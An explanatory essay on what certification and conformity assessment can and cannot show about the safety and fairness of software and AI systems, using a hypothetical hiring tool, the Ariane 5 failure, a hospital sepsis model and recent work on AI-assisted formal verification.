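# What certification can and cannot say about the safety and ethics of software and AI systems

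## What conformity assessment is and what a certificate attests

Conformity assessment means showing that something meets written requirements. It includes testing, inspection, auditing and certification. Its vocabulary comes from the certification of manufactured goods, and assessors now apply it to software, AI systems and the organisations that build them. Buyers mostly encounter conformity assessment when a supplier says its AI is "certified". To know what that shows, a buyer has to find out who the assessor was, what they examined, which requirements they used, and whether anyone has checked again since.

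In a hypothetical case, a company sells a tool that ranks job applications. An independent body assesses it for ranking applications for warehouse jobs in one country, with a recruiter reading every rejection. The tool meets the requirements, so the body issues a certificate. The company later offers the tool to a hospital hiring nurses and a landlord choosing tenants, and tells both that it is certified. The certificate is genuine, but the body did not assess the tool for either of these uses.

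### The parts of an assessment

The standard vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC 17000, published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose current edition dates from 2020. The draft of ISO/IEC 17067, a guide for people who design or run assessment schemes, repeats the definitions in ISO/IEC 17000 (ISO/IEC, 2025).

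The object of conformity assessment is whatever the requirements apply to. It can be a product, a service, a process, a set of data, a design, a management system, a person, an organisation or a claim. In the example, it is the ranking tool. An assessor could instead have assessed the company, or the data it used to build the tool, and each choice would have led to a different certificate.

A specified requirement is a "need or expectation that is stated", for instance in a regulation, a standard or a technical specification. The introduction to the 2004 edition, which ISO/IEC (2020) reproduces in a marked-up comparison of the two editions, says that "conformity" itself needs no definition because conformity assessment concerns the fulfilment of specified requirements and not conformity in any wider sense. This is a serious limit for a buyer. The hospital may reasonably expect the tool to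 read foreign nursing qualifications correctly, but if nobody wrote that expectation into the requirements, no assessor had a reason to check it.

Requirements can also be so loose that meeting them shows little. ISO/IEC allow general requirements such as "safe to use" or "fit for intended purpose", but advise drafters, where possible, to state results with limiting values and tolerances, in wording that different assessors will apply the same way. Two competent assessors will probably agree on whether a tool misreads fewer than five applications in a hundred, but they may well disagree on whether it is "fair".

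With an object and a set of requirements in hand, the assessment runs through a series of steps:

1. Selection: the assessor plans the work and decides what to examine, such as a sample of past warehouse applications.
2. Determination: the assessor gathers evidence by testing, inspecting, auditing or appraising the design.
3. Review and decision: someone considers whether that evidence was suitable and sufficient, and then decides whether it demonstrates that the object meets the requirements. The answer can be no.
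4. Attestation: the body issues a statement of conformity, which may take the form of a certificate, a mark, a label or an entry in a public list.
5. Surveillance: the body repeats some or all of the work at intervals, so that the statement stays valid.

Buyers easily miss a difference in scope between the second step and the fourth. Test results apply only to the items tested, while the statement of conformity can cover the whole object. If the assessor ran two thousand applications through the ranking tool, the test report covers those two thousand. The certificate covers warehouse applications in general, and the reviewer has to judge whether the sample supports that. Some schemes stop at the test report and include no attestation, so a good test report is not a certificate. Even a certificate does not by itself give the buyer a contractual or legal guarantee.

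Surveillance varies considerably between schemes. In the simplest type of product certification that ISO/IEC describe, the assessor examines one or more samples and the body certifies the product type, with no later surveillance. The attestation does not cover items the manufacturer produces afterwards. Other types add later samples from the factory or the open market, assessments of the production process, or audits of the manufacturer's management system. These types are awkward to apply to software because copies of one release are identical, so the closest equivalent to a later production item is the next release. Under the simplest type, a certificate for version 3 of the ranking tool would not cover version 4. ISO/IEC leave each scheme to decide how much an object may change before it needs reassessment.

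A scheme consists of the object to be assessed, the requirements and the assessment methods. Whoever writes a scheme must decide how detailed to make its rules. General rules let it cover many kinds of product but leave the details to each assessing body, so two bodies may do quite different amounts of work for the same certificate. Detailed rules make certificates more comparable, but they narrow the scheme and make it slower to adopt new methods. The choice is difficult for AI because products and test methods both change quickly.

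### Who makes the statement

ISO/IEC sort assessments by the assessor's relation to the object.

| Assessor | Who this can be | Name of the statement | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First party | The supplier, designer or owner, or a consultant under their control | Declaration | The company tests its own tool and declares that it meets the requirements |
| Second party | A purchaser or user, or an organisation that represents users | No standard name | The warehouse employer runs its own trial before it buys |
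| Third party | A body that is independent of the supplier and has no user interest | Certification | An outside body assesses the tool and issues a certificate |

The consultant in the first row matters because a supplier can hire an outside firm to audit its AI and then advertise an "external audit". If the firm acts on the supplier's behalf and under its control, the audit is still a first-party activity. A supplier's declaration may rest on excellent evidence, since the supplier knows the product best, but it lacks a decision by someone with nothing to gain from the sale.

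A third-party certification body can charge the clients whose products it certifies. ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services, lists paying fees among the things a client may have to do to obtain and keep certification (ISO/IEC, 2012). To protect its impartiality, the certification body may not design, manufacture, distribute or maintain the product it certifies, or offer consultancy to its clients. It must also identify risks to its impartiality on an ongoing basis and show how it deals with them.

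Accreditation is the check on certification bodies themselves. The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines it as third-party attestation that a conformity assessment body is competent, impartial and consistent in specific activities. The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, for example, is a form that India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB) uses when a certification body applies for accreditation to certify AI management systems. Clause by clause, the applicant enters which of its own documents meets each requirement, and NABCB's assessors add their comments. The assessors are reviewing the certification body and do not examine any AI system at this stage, so a supplier who calls its AI product "accredited" is misusing the word.

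Accreditation is also optional, at least for ISO. Its *How to become a certification body* recommends that bodies certifying management systems follow ISO's rules, but leaves each body to decide whether to have an accreditation body verify that it does. So an independent certificate may come from a body whose competence nobody has checked. ISO itself neither certifies nor accredits, according to its *How to verify an accredited certification*, so anyone who holds an "ISO certificate" got it from another organisation.

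### Certifying a management system and certifying a product

A management system is the set of policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to set and pursue its objectives. ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO/IEC, 2015) sets the rules for bodies that certify such systems for quality, the environment, information security and, more recently, AI. Certification is meant to demonstrate that the system conforms to the specified requirements and can consistently achieve its stated policy and objectives, and that the organisation has put it into effect.

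The organisation sets these objectives itself, including under ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard for AI. A note to the definitions in *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' identical adoption of the text, makes the organisation responsible for setting its AI objectives. Two companies can therefore both hold valid certificates while one has much more demanding objectives than the other.

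Product certification under ISO/IEC 17065 covers what the buyer will use. It aims to give confidence that a product, process or service fulfils specified requirements, and software counts as a product. The scope of certification must identify the product, the scheme, and the standards the product meets, with their publication dates. The client agrees to keep its claims consistent with that scope and to tell the certification body without delay about changes that may affect conformity, including modifications to the product. The standard is being revised, and the German standards institute lists a final draft from August 2026 that aligns its terms with the 2020 vocabulary (DIN, 2026).

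Suppose the company in the example held both kinds of certificate. The warehouse employer could learn from the management system certificate that the company has working procedures for managing its AI, which is a reason to expect it to notice problems and deal with them. The employer could not learn from it how well the tool ranks people. The product certificate would provide evidence about the tool itself, within the certificate's scope, but much less about how the company behaves in general.

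The rules are evidently meant to stop suppliers from presenting management system certification as product certification. Under the clauses in the NABCB form, a client may not put a management system mark on a product or its packaging, or use it in any other way that readers could take as a sign of product conformity. The client may state on the packaging that its management system is certified, if the statement names the standard and the certification body and does not imply that the product is certified. A certificate for an AI management system must also include a statement that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

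Some of the product schemes that ISO and IEC describe combine the two kinds of evidence by testing samples and auditing the manufacturer's management system. ISO (2025) notes that ISO/IEC 42006, its standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, can also form part of wider schemes for AI products under ISO/IEC 17065. Combining tests with audits suits software well because the tests cover the current release and the audit gives some reason to trust the supplier with the next one.

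### Requirements on a process and requirements on a result

Certified objects can meet different kinds of requirements. Some standards prescribe a process, meaning steps that an organisation has to carry out. Examples are ISO/IEC 42001 and IEEE 7000, a standard for working ethical values into the design of a system. Other standards set a performance threshold that the product has to reach.

For the ranking tool, a process requirement might be that the company compares the tool's results for men and women before each release and keeps a record. A performance requirement might be that the tool shortlists qualified women and qualified men at rates within five percentage points of each other. A company that runs the comparison, finds a gap of twenty points and files the record has met the first requirement but failed the second. A better process standard would also require the company to act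 on the gap, though it might let the company decide how large a gap is acceptable.

Thresholds also have weaknesses. A tool with no process behind it can meet a threshold on the day of the test and miss it after the next update. Somebody also has to choose the number, and a number that suits warehouse work may not suit nursing. Where experts cannot agree on a limit, a standards committee may only be able to require a process.

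Management system certificates generally rest on process requirements. Product certificates may also rest on more than performance, because a product scheme can include requirements such as a documented risk analysis for the product. A buyer who learns that a certificate covers the product itself should still ask whether anyone measured the product's performance, and against what limit.

### Safety, residual risk and foreseeable misuse

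ISO/IEC Guide 51 (2014), which gives drafters of standards guidance on safety, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". By this definition, a safe product can still carry some risk, although many buyers will read "certified safe" as a promise that nothing can go wrong. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society", and the guide treats "acceptable risk" as a synonym. Residual risk is what remains after measures to reduce risk are in place.

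Under this definition, every product carries some residual risk, even if it meets every safety requirement. The guide also advises against describing a product simply as "safe". The tolerable level of risk depends on context and current values, so it can differ between a workplace and a home, and it can change over time. ISO/IEC call for reviewing it when new technology or knowledge makes further improvement affordable. An unchanged product that was safe in this sense ten years ago may therefore not be safe now.

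ISO/IEC Guide 51 also requires the drafters of a safety standard to consider both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Intended use is use that follows the information supplied with the product or, where there is none, generally understood patterns of use. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". In the warehouse case, an obvious candidate is a recruiter who has four hundred rejections to read by Friday and starts approving them unread. The company never intended that, but it was easy to predict.

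In the landlord's case, by contrast, the company itself offers the tool for choosing tenants. Under the guide's definition, this becomes an intended use once the information supplied with the tool covers it, even though nobody has assessed the tool for that use. A landlord who used the tool on tenants against the instructions would be misusing it.

Guide 51's definition of harm is also limited to injury or damage to people's health, and damage to property or the environment. If the tool ranks a warehouse applicant low for a bad reason, the applicant loses the chance of a job, and that loss does not clearly fit the definition. The tool could therefore be safe in the guide's sense and still treat people unfairly. A certificate will cover fairness only if the requirements include it.

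## Why a safety or ethics claim holds only for stated conditions of use

A certificate is evidence mainly for the uses it names. The ranking tool may also rank nurses well, but its certificate for ranking warehouse workers gives a hospital only weak evidence that it will. Tests only sample the conditions a system will meet. The harm an error causes depends on the people and equipment around the system. Some measures of fairness change with the mix of applicants, even when the software stays the same.

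The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a US report on how to build and justify trust in software, starts from the premise that "no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions". It concludes that a claim of dependability is useful only if it is explicit.

### Tests cover a sample of conditions

Suppose an assessor gives the ranking tool 3,000 warehouse applications and it misreads none of them. Its true error rate may still be above zero, because the sample may by chance have left out applications it would misread. A short calculation gives a plausible upper limit for that rate.

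Let p be the chance that the tool misreads an application picked at random from the test conditions. The chance that it reads one correctly is 1 − p. If the trials are independent, the chance that it reads n in a row correctly is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would have given a clean run less than a 5% chance. The limit is therefore the value at which

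(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n. With 3,000 error-free trials, it is about 0.1% of applications. One misreading among the 3,000 would raise it to about 0.16%.

The formula assumes that the assessor drew the applications at random from the kind the tool will process and noticed every misreading. If 2,000 of the 3,000 were near-copies of one another, the assessor learned much less than from 3,000 distinct applications.

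Now the hospital buys the tool. Suppose 98% of its applications resemble the warehouse ones, but 2% are unlike anything in the test, perhaps because they list foreign nursing qualifications. The warehouse test gives no evidence about those 2%, and in the worst case the tool misreads all of them. The bound on the overall error rate is then 0.98 × 0.1% + 2%, or about 2.1%, roughly twenty times the figure for warehouse work. More warehouse testing barely helps:

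| Clean warehouse trials | Bound for warehouse applications | Worst case at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 2.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2.01% |

A tool that reads 98% of applications almost perfectly is unlikely to fail on all the rest, as the worst case assumes. But anyone who expects it to read those remaining applications correctly is relying on what they know about how the tool works, and the test result adds no support for that expectation.

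The hospital can lower the worst-case figure with little extra work by testing the unfamiliar applications directly. If it collects 150 of them and the tool reads them all correctly, the same formula limits the error rate on that kind to about 2%. They make up only 2% of the total, so the overall worst case falls from 2.1% to about 0.14%. Confidence in the combined figure is below 95% but at least 90%, because two bounds have to hold at once. It is hard, though, to know in advance which applications are unfamiliar.

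Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that people who speak of a program's reliability really mean its reliability in a particular environment. The same operating system, for example, can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They added that nobody knew how to measure the "stress" that an environment puts on software, so nobody could convert a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another. A bridge built for twice the expected load has a margin for surprises, but software usually has no comparable measure of load. It can handle a huge number of ordinary inputs and then fail on one odd combination.

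Even in a fixed environment, testing cannot support the strongest claims. Safety engineers often require that critical aircraft systems suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini report that even this rate leaves about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for a similar target, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in about ten billion hours, so testers would wait an average of more than a million years to see a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

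Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with a different argument. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after watching a program run for t₀ hours without failing. On their assumptions, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. The observer would therefore need to watch a billion hours of failure-free operation to give even odds on another billion.

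A development method's record of success adds only limited support to a supplier's test results. Littlewood and Strigini also examined how much confidence such a record justifies. If a method has produced n successful products in n attempts, and the observer started with no opinion about it, the chance that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, the chance that the next product fails is one in twelve. Even this estimate is generous to the supplier because it treats the new product as similar to the old ones, so the same record in warehouse software would be weaker evidence for a nursing tool.

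Faster computers have not overturned these results, which are more than thirty years old. Butler and Finelli noted an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to about sixteen months. The ranking tool is closer to this case than to a flight computer, and an assessor could run a year's applications through it overnight. Someone must still decide whether the tool handled each application correctly, which can take far longer than running it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international functional safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate by such testing.

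A statistical claim about a system therefore needs a failure rate and a description of the inputs the rate applies to. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a public authority set both before anyone certifies an AI system.

### The same behaviour can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) traces the failure to software that had worked on the rocket's predecessor, Ariane 4.

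Both rockets carried an inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's position and movement, and an identical backup. The Ariane 5 engineers reused the Ariane 4 design almost unchanged. One of its routines aligned the unit before launch and served no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight so that the launch team could restart the countdown quickly if they had to halt it at the last moment. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have common software.

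The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, a format that cannot hold values above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number exceeded that limit. The backup unit stopped first, and the active unit stopped for the same reason less than a tenth of a second later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened.

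The engineers had found seven variables that might overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the load on the processor and partly because they believed each was physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That was true of the horizontal velocity variable on Ariane 4, whose trajectory kept it within the limit. Nobody appears to have checked the reasoning against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's requirements.

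An assessor who compared the unit with its written requirements could have passed it despite this omission. The supplier had tested the unit rigorously, in some respects beyond what Ariane 5 was expected to need. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that the supplier was only following its specification when it made the processor shut down after an error. The project team left the real units out of its simulations of the complete flight, partly because it considered them already fully qualified. The Board accepted the team's technical reasons for this but saw a "definite risk" in relying on earlier qualification or on previous use on Ariane 4.

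The Board blamed errors of specification and design, and a more careful programmer would have protected all seven variables. But the flaw could not cause a failure on Ariane 4. Whether it was dangerous depended on the rocket's trajectory, which nobody could have learned by studying the code alone. Shutting down after an error also made sense against random hardware faults, since a healthy backup would take over, but it was useless against a fault that both units shared.

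The Board wanted every mission-critical device to come with a "declaration of limitation", a statement of the operating restrictions that follow from its design. The declaration for this unit would have included a maximum horizontal velocity, which an engineer could have compared with the planned trajectory.

The conditions in which an AI system is used usually include people. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts when equipment will fail. The risk comes less from the prediction itself than from how operators interpret it, how maintenance schedules change, and whether false alarms lead people to ignore the model. Acceptable error rates also differ between fields. A rate of missed cases that is acceptable in content moderation would be too high in medical diagnosis.

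A widely used hospital model shows how much the conditions of use can matter. Epic, a large US supplier of health record software, offered a model that scored inpatients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems and reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This measure is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

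Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked the model on records of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The model's area under the curve was only 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

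The study's results are not directly comparable with Epic's figures because the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. The team also used past records from a single institution and did not measure whether the alerts helped patients. Epic objected that the study ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. That criticism may be fair, but in making it Epic also concedes that a buyer cannot rely on the supplier's original figures without local work.

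In Michigan, the model flagged only 183 sepsis patients whose doctors had not given antibiotics promptly, 7% of all the sepsis cases. Most of the patients it caught were already receiving treatment. An alert's usefulness depends on what the staff would have noticed without it, so the same alerts could be more useful on a ward where doctors respond more slowly.

Later studies support this reading better than the view that the model was simply bad. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model Across 9 Networked Hospitals in the US* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) found areas under the curve from 0.55 to 0.73 within one hospital network. Conditions can also change at a single site. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that total alerts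 rose by 43% around the arrival of the first COVID-19 patients, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

A randomised trial in one emergency department had a favourable result (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022, *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis Early Warning System in the Emergency Department Setting*). When doctors and pharmacists saw the model's warnings, patients typically received antibiotics after about 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours without the warnings. Here the warnings reached people who could act on them early. A certificate that named only the model could not accurately describe both this department and the Michigan wards.

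### Fairness depends on who applies

Suppose the ranking tool shortlists 80% of qualified applicants and, by mistake, 10% of unqualified ones. Suppose also that these two rates stay exactly the same wherever anyone uses it. An employer who reads the shortlist will care about its precision, meaning the share of shortlisted people who are actually qualified. That share depends heavily on how many qualified people applied:

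| Out of 1,000 applicants | Half are qualified | A tenth are qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 500 | 100 |
| Qualified and on the shortlist | 400 | 80 |
| Unqualified and on the shortlist | 50 | 90 |
| Precision | 400 / 450 = 89% | 80 / 170 = 47% |

In the right-hand column the tool is no worse at judging any individual, but there are so many more unqualified people that the 10% it gets wrong outnumber the 80% of qualified people it gets right. The low precision in the Michigan study is partly due to the same effect. That model caught 33% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 17% of the other stays. At those rates, its precision would rise from 12% to about 33% if sepsis occurred in 20% of stays instead of 7%.

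This affects fairness claims that compare groups. Suppose the assessor of the warehouse tool compared applicants who trained in the country with applicants who trained abroad. Half of each group was qualified, so precision was 89% for both, and the assessor recorded that the tool treated the groups equally by this measure. The hospital then uses the tool for nurses. Half of the applicants who trained in the country hold a valid nursing licence, but only a tenth of those who trained abroad do. Precision is now 89% for the first group and 47% for the second, although the code has not changed. Recruiters may well learn to distrust every foreign-trained nurse on the shortlist, including those who are qualified.

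The company could try to restore equal precision by making the tool stricter with the second group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed why this creates another inequality. Her work concerned scores that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, but the algebra applies to any yes-or-no prediction. If p is the share of a group that is qualified, then

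false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true-positive rate.

When p differs between two groups, an imperfect tool cannot have equal precision, equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates for both. In the nursing example, suppose the company raises precision for foreign-trained applicants to 89% and still shortlists 80% of the qualified ones. The formula then gives a false-positive rate of about 1.1%, compared with 10% for the other group. An unqualified applicant trained in the country would be nine times as likely to be shortlisted as one trained abroad.

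An assessor might avoid the difficulty by choosing a measure that does not contain p, such as whether the tool shortlists qualified women and qualified men at similar rates. A change in the proportion of qualified applicants does not by itself affect this measure. But the true-positive rate, the share of qualified applicants the tool shortlists, can still vary with the applicants sampled, because some qualified applicants are harder for the tool to identify than others. If most qualified foreign-trained nurses describe their licence in an unfamiliar format, the tool will miss more of them.

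Bisconti and Galisai suggest a practical way to state the condition. A standard for a medical use could require a minimum detection rate and a maximum false-alarm rate "at defined prevalence ranges", meaning stated ranges of how common the illness is. A fairness claim for the ranking tool could likewise state the share of qualified applicants in each group for which the claim holds.

Some differences between settings are harder to quantify. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, Boyd and colleagues (2019) describe a "portability trap", in which people reuse an algorithm designed for one social setting in another without seeing that it may mislead or do harm there. They trace this to the habit of writing reusable code, which is good programming practice. On their account, fairness depends on the people, institutions and software together, so it may not carry over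 when only the software moves to a new setting.

If the company in the example built its tool from records of who stayed in a warehouse job for six months, the tool learned which applicants are "qualified" for warehouse work, not which would be good tenants for the landlord. The law on what a landlord may consider is also different, and so are the consequences, because a rejected applicant may have nowhere to live. These differences would remain even if the statistics matched perfectly. The people affected should help decide which differences matter most, and IEEE 7000 sets out a way to ask them.

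Selbst and colleagues' argument has limits, because some ethical properties hold across different uses. If the tool never receives an applicant's photograph, that is true whether the applicants are nurses, tenants or warehouse workers, and a certificate could state it without naming any use. But such a claim describes how engineers built the tool. It falls well short of what most buyers understand by "fair", because the tool could still infer a great deal about an applicant from a name or an address.

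### What formal proof changes

The strongest objection to all this comes from formal verification. Engineers state a property of a program mathematically and prove that the program has it for every input the statement allows. Another program, called a proof checker, checks each step. If the proof is sound, the 3/n bound no longer matters, because the proof doesn't rely on a sample.

Until recently, machine-checked proofs took experts so long to write that few projects could use them. AI has shortened the work. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that language models are well suited to writing proofs because their mistakes do little damage. The checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model has to try again. Engineers have also verified the checker, which is a small program.

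Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Anthropic's model Claude to prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work began from fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to try to make it crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 of these test programs, once compiled, exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. That is far more inputs than any computer could try, whereas a fuzz test covers only a sample, however long it runs. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

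This removes the sampling limit for the properties it covers. It also supersedes a 1993 judgement by Littlewood and Strigini, who thought that proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet. They also identified a difficulty that better proof techniques would not remove. A proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, and either part of that description may not match the real world.

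A product's description can omit what the buyer cares about. A library may decode a document wrongly even if the proof that it never crashes is valid. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, studied this gap in programs that AI had both written and verified. They reproduced another team's method using Claude Opus 4.7 on 164 short programming tasks. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the resulting programs, but only 1.9% of those carried a guarantee tied to a separately stated specification. Nearly 95% contained no formal statement of what the output should be. The method did not require one, so the result shows more about how little "verified" can mean than about whether the programs were wrong.

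In their second experiment, Vempaty and colleagues tested their own system, which rejects any program whose guarantee does not refer to the specification. Even so, on two other sets of tasks, 11% and 15% of the verified programs failed tests that the system had not been given. In one of their examples, the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the formal specification requires only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returns zero meets it. As Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec*, the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technique but notes that people mean many different things by "formally verified".

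The description of the environment can also be wrong. Anthropic's proofs assume a particular model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Researchers are extending such models to more systems. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof that covers a complete program running under Linux on the x86 processors common in ordinary computers. The proof starts from the machine code, so nobody has to trust that the compiler translated the program correctly.

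Ariane 5 shows both the value and the limit of a proof. An engineer proving that the velocity number would always fit into 16 bits would have had to assume a maximum horizontal velocity. If the engineer had used the figures for Ariane 4, the proof would have been correct, and the new rocket would still have broken up. The proof would have failed with the figures for Ariane 5, exposing the error before launch. Either way, the engineer would have had to write the assumption down, where a colleague could have questioned it. That would have helped considerably, because the actual project recorded no reason for the decision in the code, and outside reviewers could not see the assumption in the mass of documents.

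Proof is harder to achieve for a tool like the one in the example. Levy and Perl report that exact verification of neural networks becomes impractical beyond a few thousand neurons, far fewer than a modern language model has. Misreading an application is also hard to define mathematically, and correct behaviour is even harder to specify for a general-purpose model that people use for thousands of tasks.

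A proof can still be useful when its assumptions are clear. With the error rates above, a line of algebra shows that the tool's precision is at least 84% whenever between 40% and 60% of applicants are qualified. Whether next year's nursing applicants fall within that range depends on the labour market, so the hospital has to check by counting how many are qualified.

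## Stating the context of use and deriving ethical requirements with the IEEE 7000 series

When a claim holds only under certain conditions, someone has to state them, usually in a context-of-use description. This records who will use the system, whom it affects, what people do with it, and in what surroundings. The hospital could have compared such a description of the ranking tool with its own plans and seen that the description left out nursing.

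The ethical design method of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) also begins with the context of use. In IEEE 7000-2021, a project team describes that context, works out which values are at stake there, and turns them into requirements that engineers can build and test. ISO and IEC have since adopted the text as ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022). Related IEEE standards cover transparency (7001), algorithmic bias (7003) and fail-safe design (7009). IEEE (2021) offers IEEE 7000 free of charge through its GET program, so a buyer can check a supplier's claim against the standard's wording.

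### Writing the description

ISO 25063 is a standard format for context-of-use descriptions, designed for usability work. The draft second edition, ISO's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), defines the context of use as the "combination of users, goals and tasks, resources, and environment". The writer of a description names each group of users, lists its tasks with the goal of each task and the resources it needs, and describes the technical, physical and social environments. Primary users carry out the tasks, secondary users support them, and indirect users receive the output without operating the system.

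An ethical claim needs two more entries. The first lists affected people who are not users, such as an applicant whom the tool ranks last and who may never see its output. A writer who lists only users could leave that applicant out. The second lists exclusions, meaning uses that the supplier has considered and does not cover. The ISO draft has no required element for these.

A description for the ranking tool might look like this:

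| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Users | Recruiters at warehouse companies who have completed the supplier's half-day training |
| Affected people | Applicants, including those who trained abroad or write in a second language; current staff who will work with the people hired |
| Task and goal | Rank applications for picking, packing and forklift jobs so that a recruiter can draw up a shortlist. The recruiter reads every rejection and can reverse it |
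| Equipment | Version 3 of the tool; typed applications in the national language |
| Physical setting | An office, with a screen that shows a whole application at once |
| Social and organisational setting | One country's employment law; at most 60 rejections per recruiter per day; between 40% and 60% of applicants qualified |
| Exclusions | Other occupations, promotion and dismissal, choosing tenants, handwritten applications, and rejection without a recruiter's reading |

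For each relevant characteristic of a user group, ISO asks for the range of typical values, so a tester can sample both ends. Ranges are also useful for describing affected people. If applicants' command of the language runs from basic to fluent, testing only fluent applicants would miss the people most likely to have trouble.

The last exclusion, approving rejections unread, is foreseeable misuse, and listing it as excluded does not prevent it. The company uses the entry to warn the employer that the claim does not cover unread rejections, but it still has to plan for them.

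Much of this information is hard to gather without visiting the workplace. The ISO draft describes contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people at work and asks what they are doing and why. Recruiters may sincerely say in an interview that they read every rejection, but a researcher who sits with them for an afternoon may see that they skim most. The writer may also find that the organisation and its users want different things. ISO gives the example of a business that requires a phone number, partly for marketing, from people who would rather not give one. The writer has to record such a conflict but does not have to resolve it.

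### Too narrow and too broad

ISO leaves the level of detail to the writer's judgement and warns that both too much and too little carry risks. For example, the writer doesn't need to specify "sufficient electrical power" where it is normally available.

Suppose the company describes the context as recruiters at a single depot, using version 3.2 in October, with as much time as they want for each application. The claim would be easy to support but almost worthless to a buyer, because it wouldn't cover a second depot or even the same depot in November. A narrow description can also be self-serving. No employer gives recruiters unlimited time, so the company would be claiming good results under conditions no customer can provide, and could blame the customer for anything that went wrong.

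Suppose the description reads "for human resources professionals who assess candidates". That would cover the hospital, but also a theatre casting a play. An assessor would have to sample applications for every occupation, and the proportion of qualified applicants could be anything, so no single precision figure would apply throughout. The team also could not say who the affected people are, so it could not consult them for the ethical work. The requirements for the Ariane 5 reference unit had a similar fault because they left out the rocket's trajectory, which turned out to be the condition that mattered.

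Two checks help to find the right level. The writer can cut any phrase whose removal would not change a test or requirement. The writer can also give two colleagues a few real situations, such as a second depot or an applicant who sends a photograph of a handwritten form, and ask them separately which ones the description covers. If they disagree, the description is too loose.

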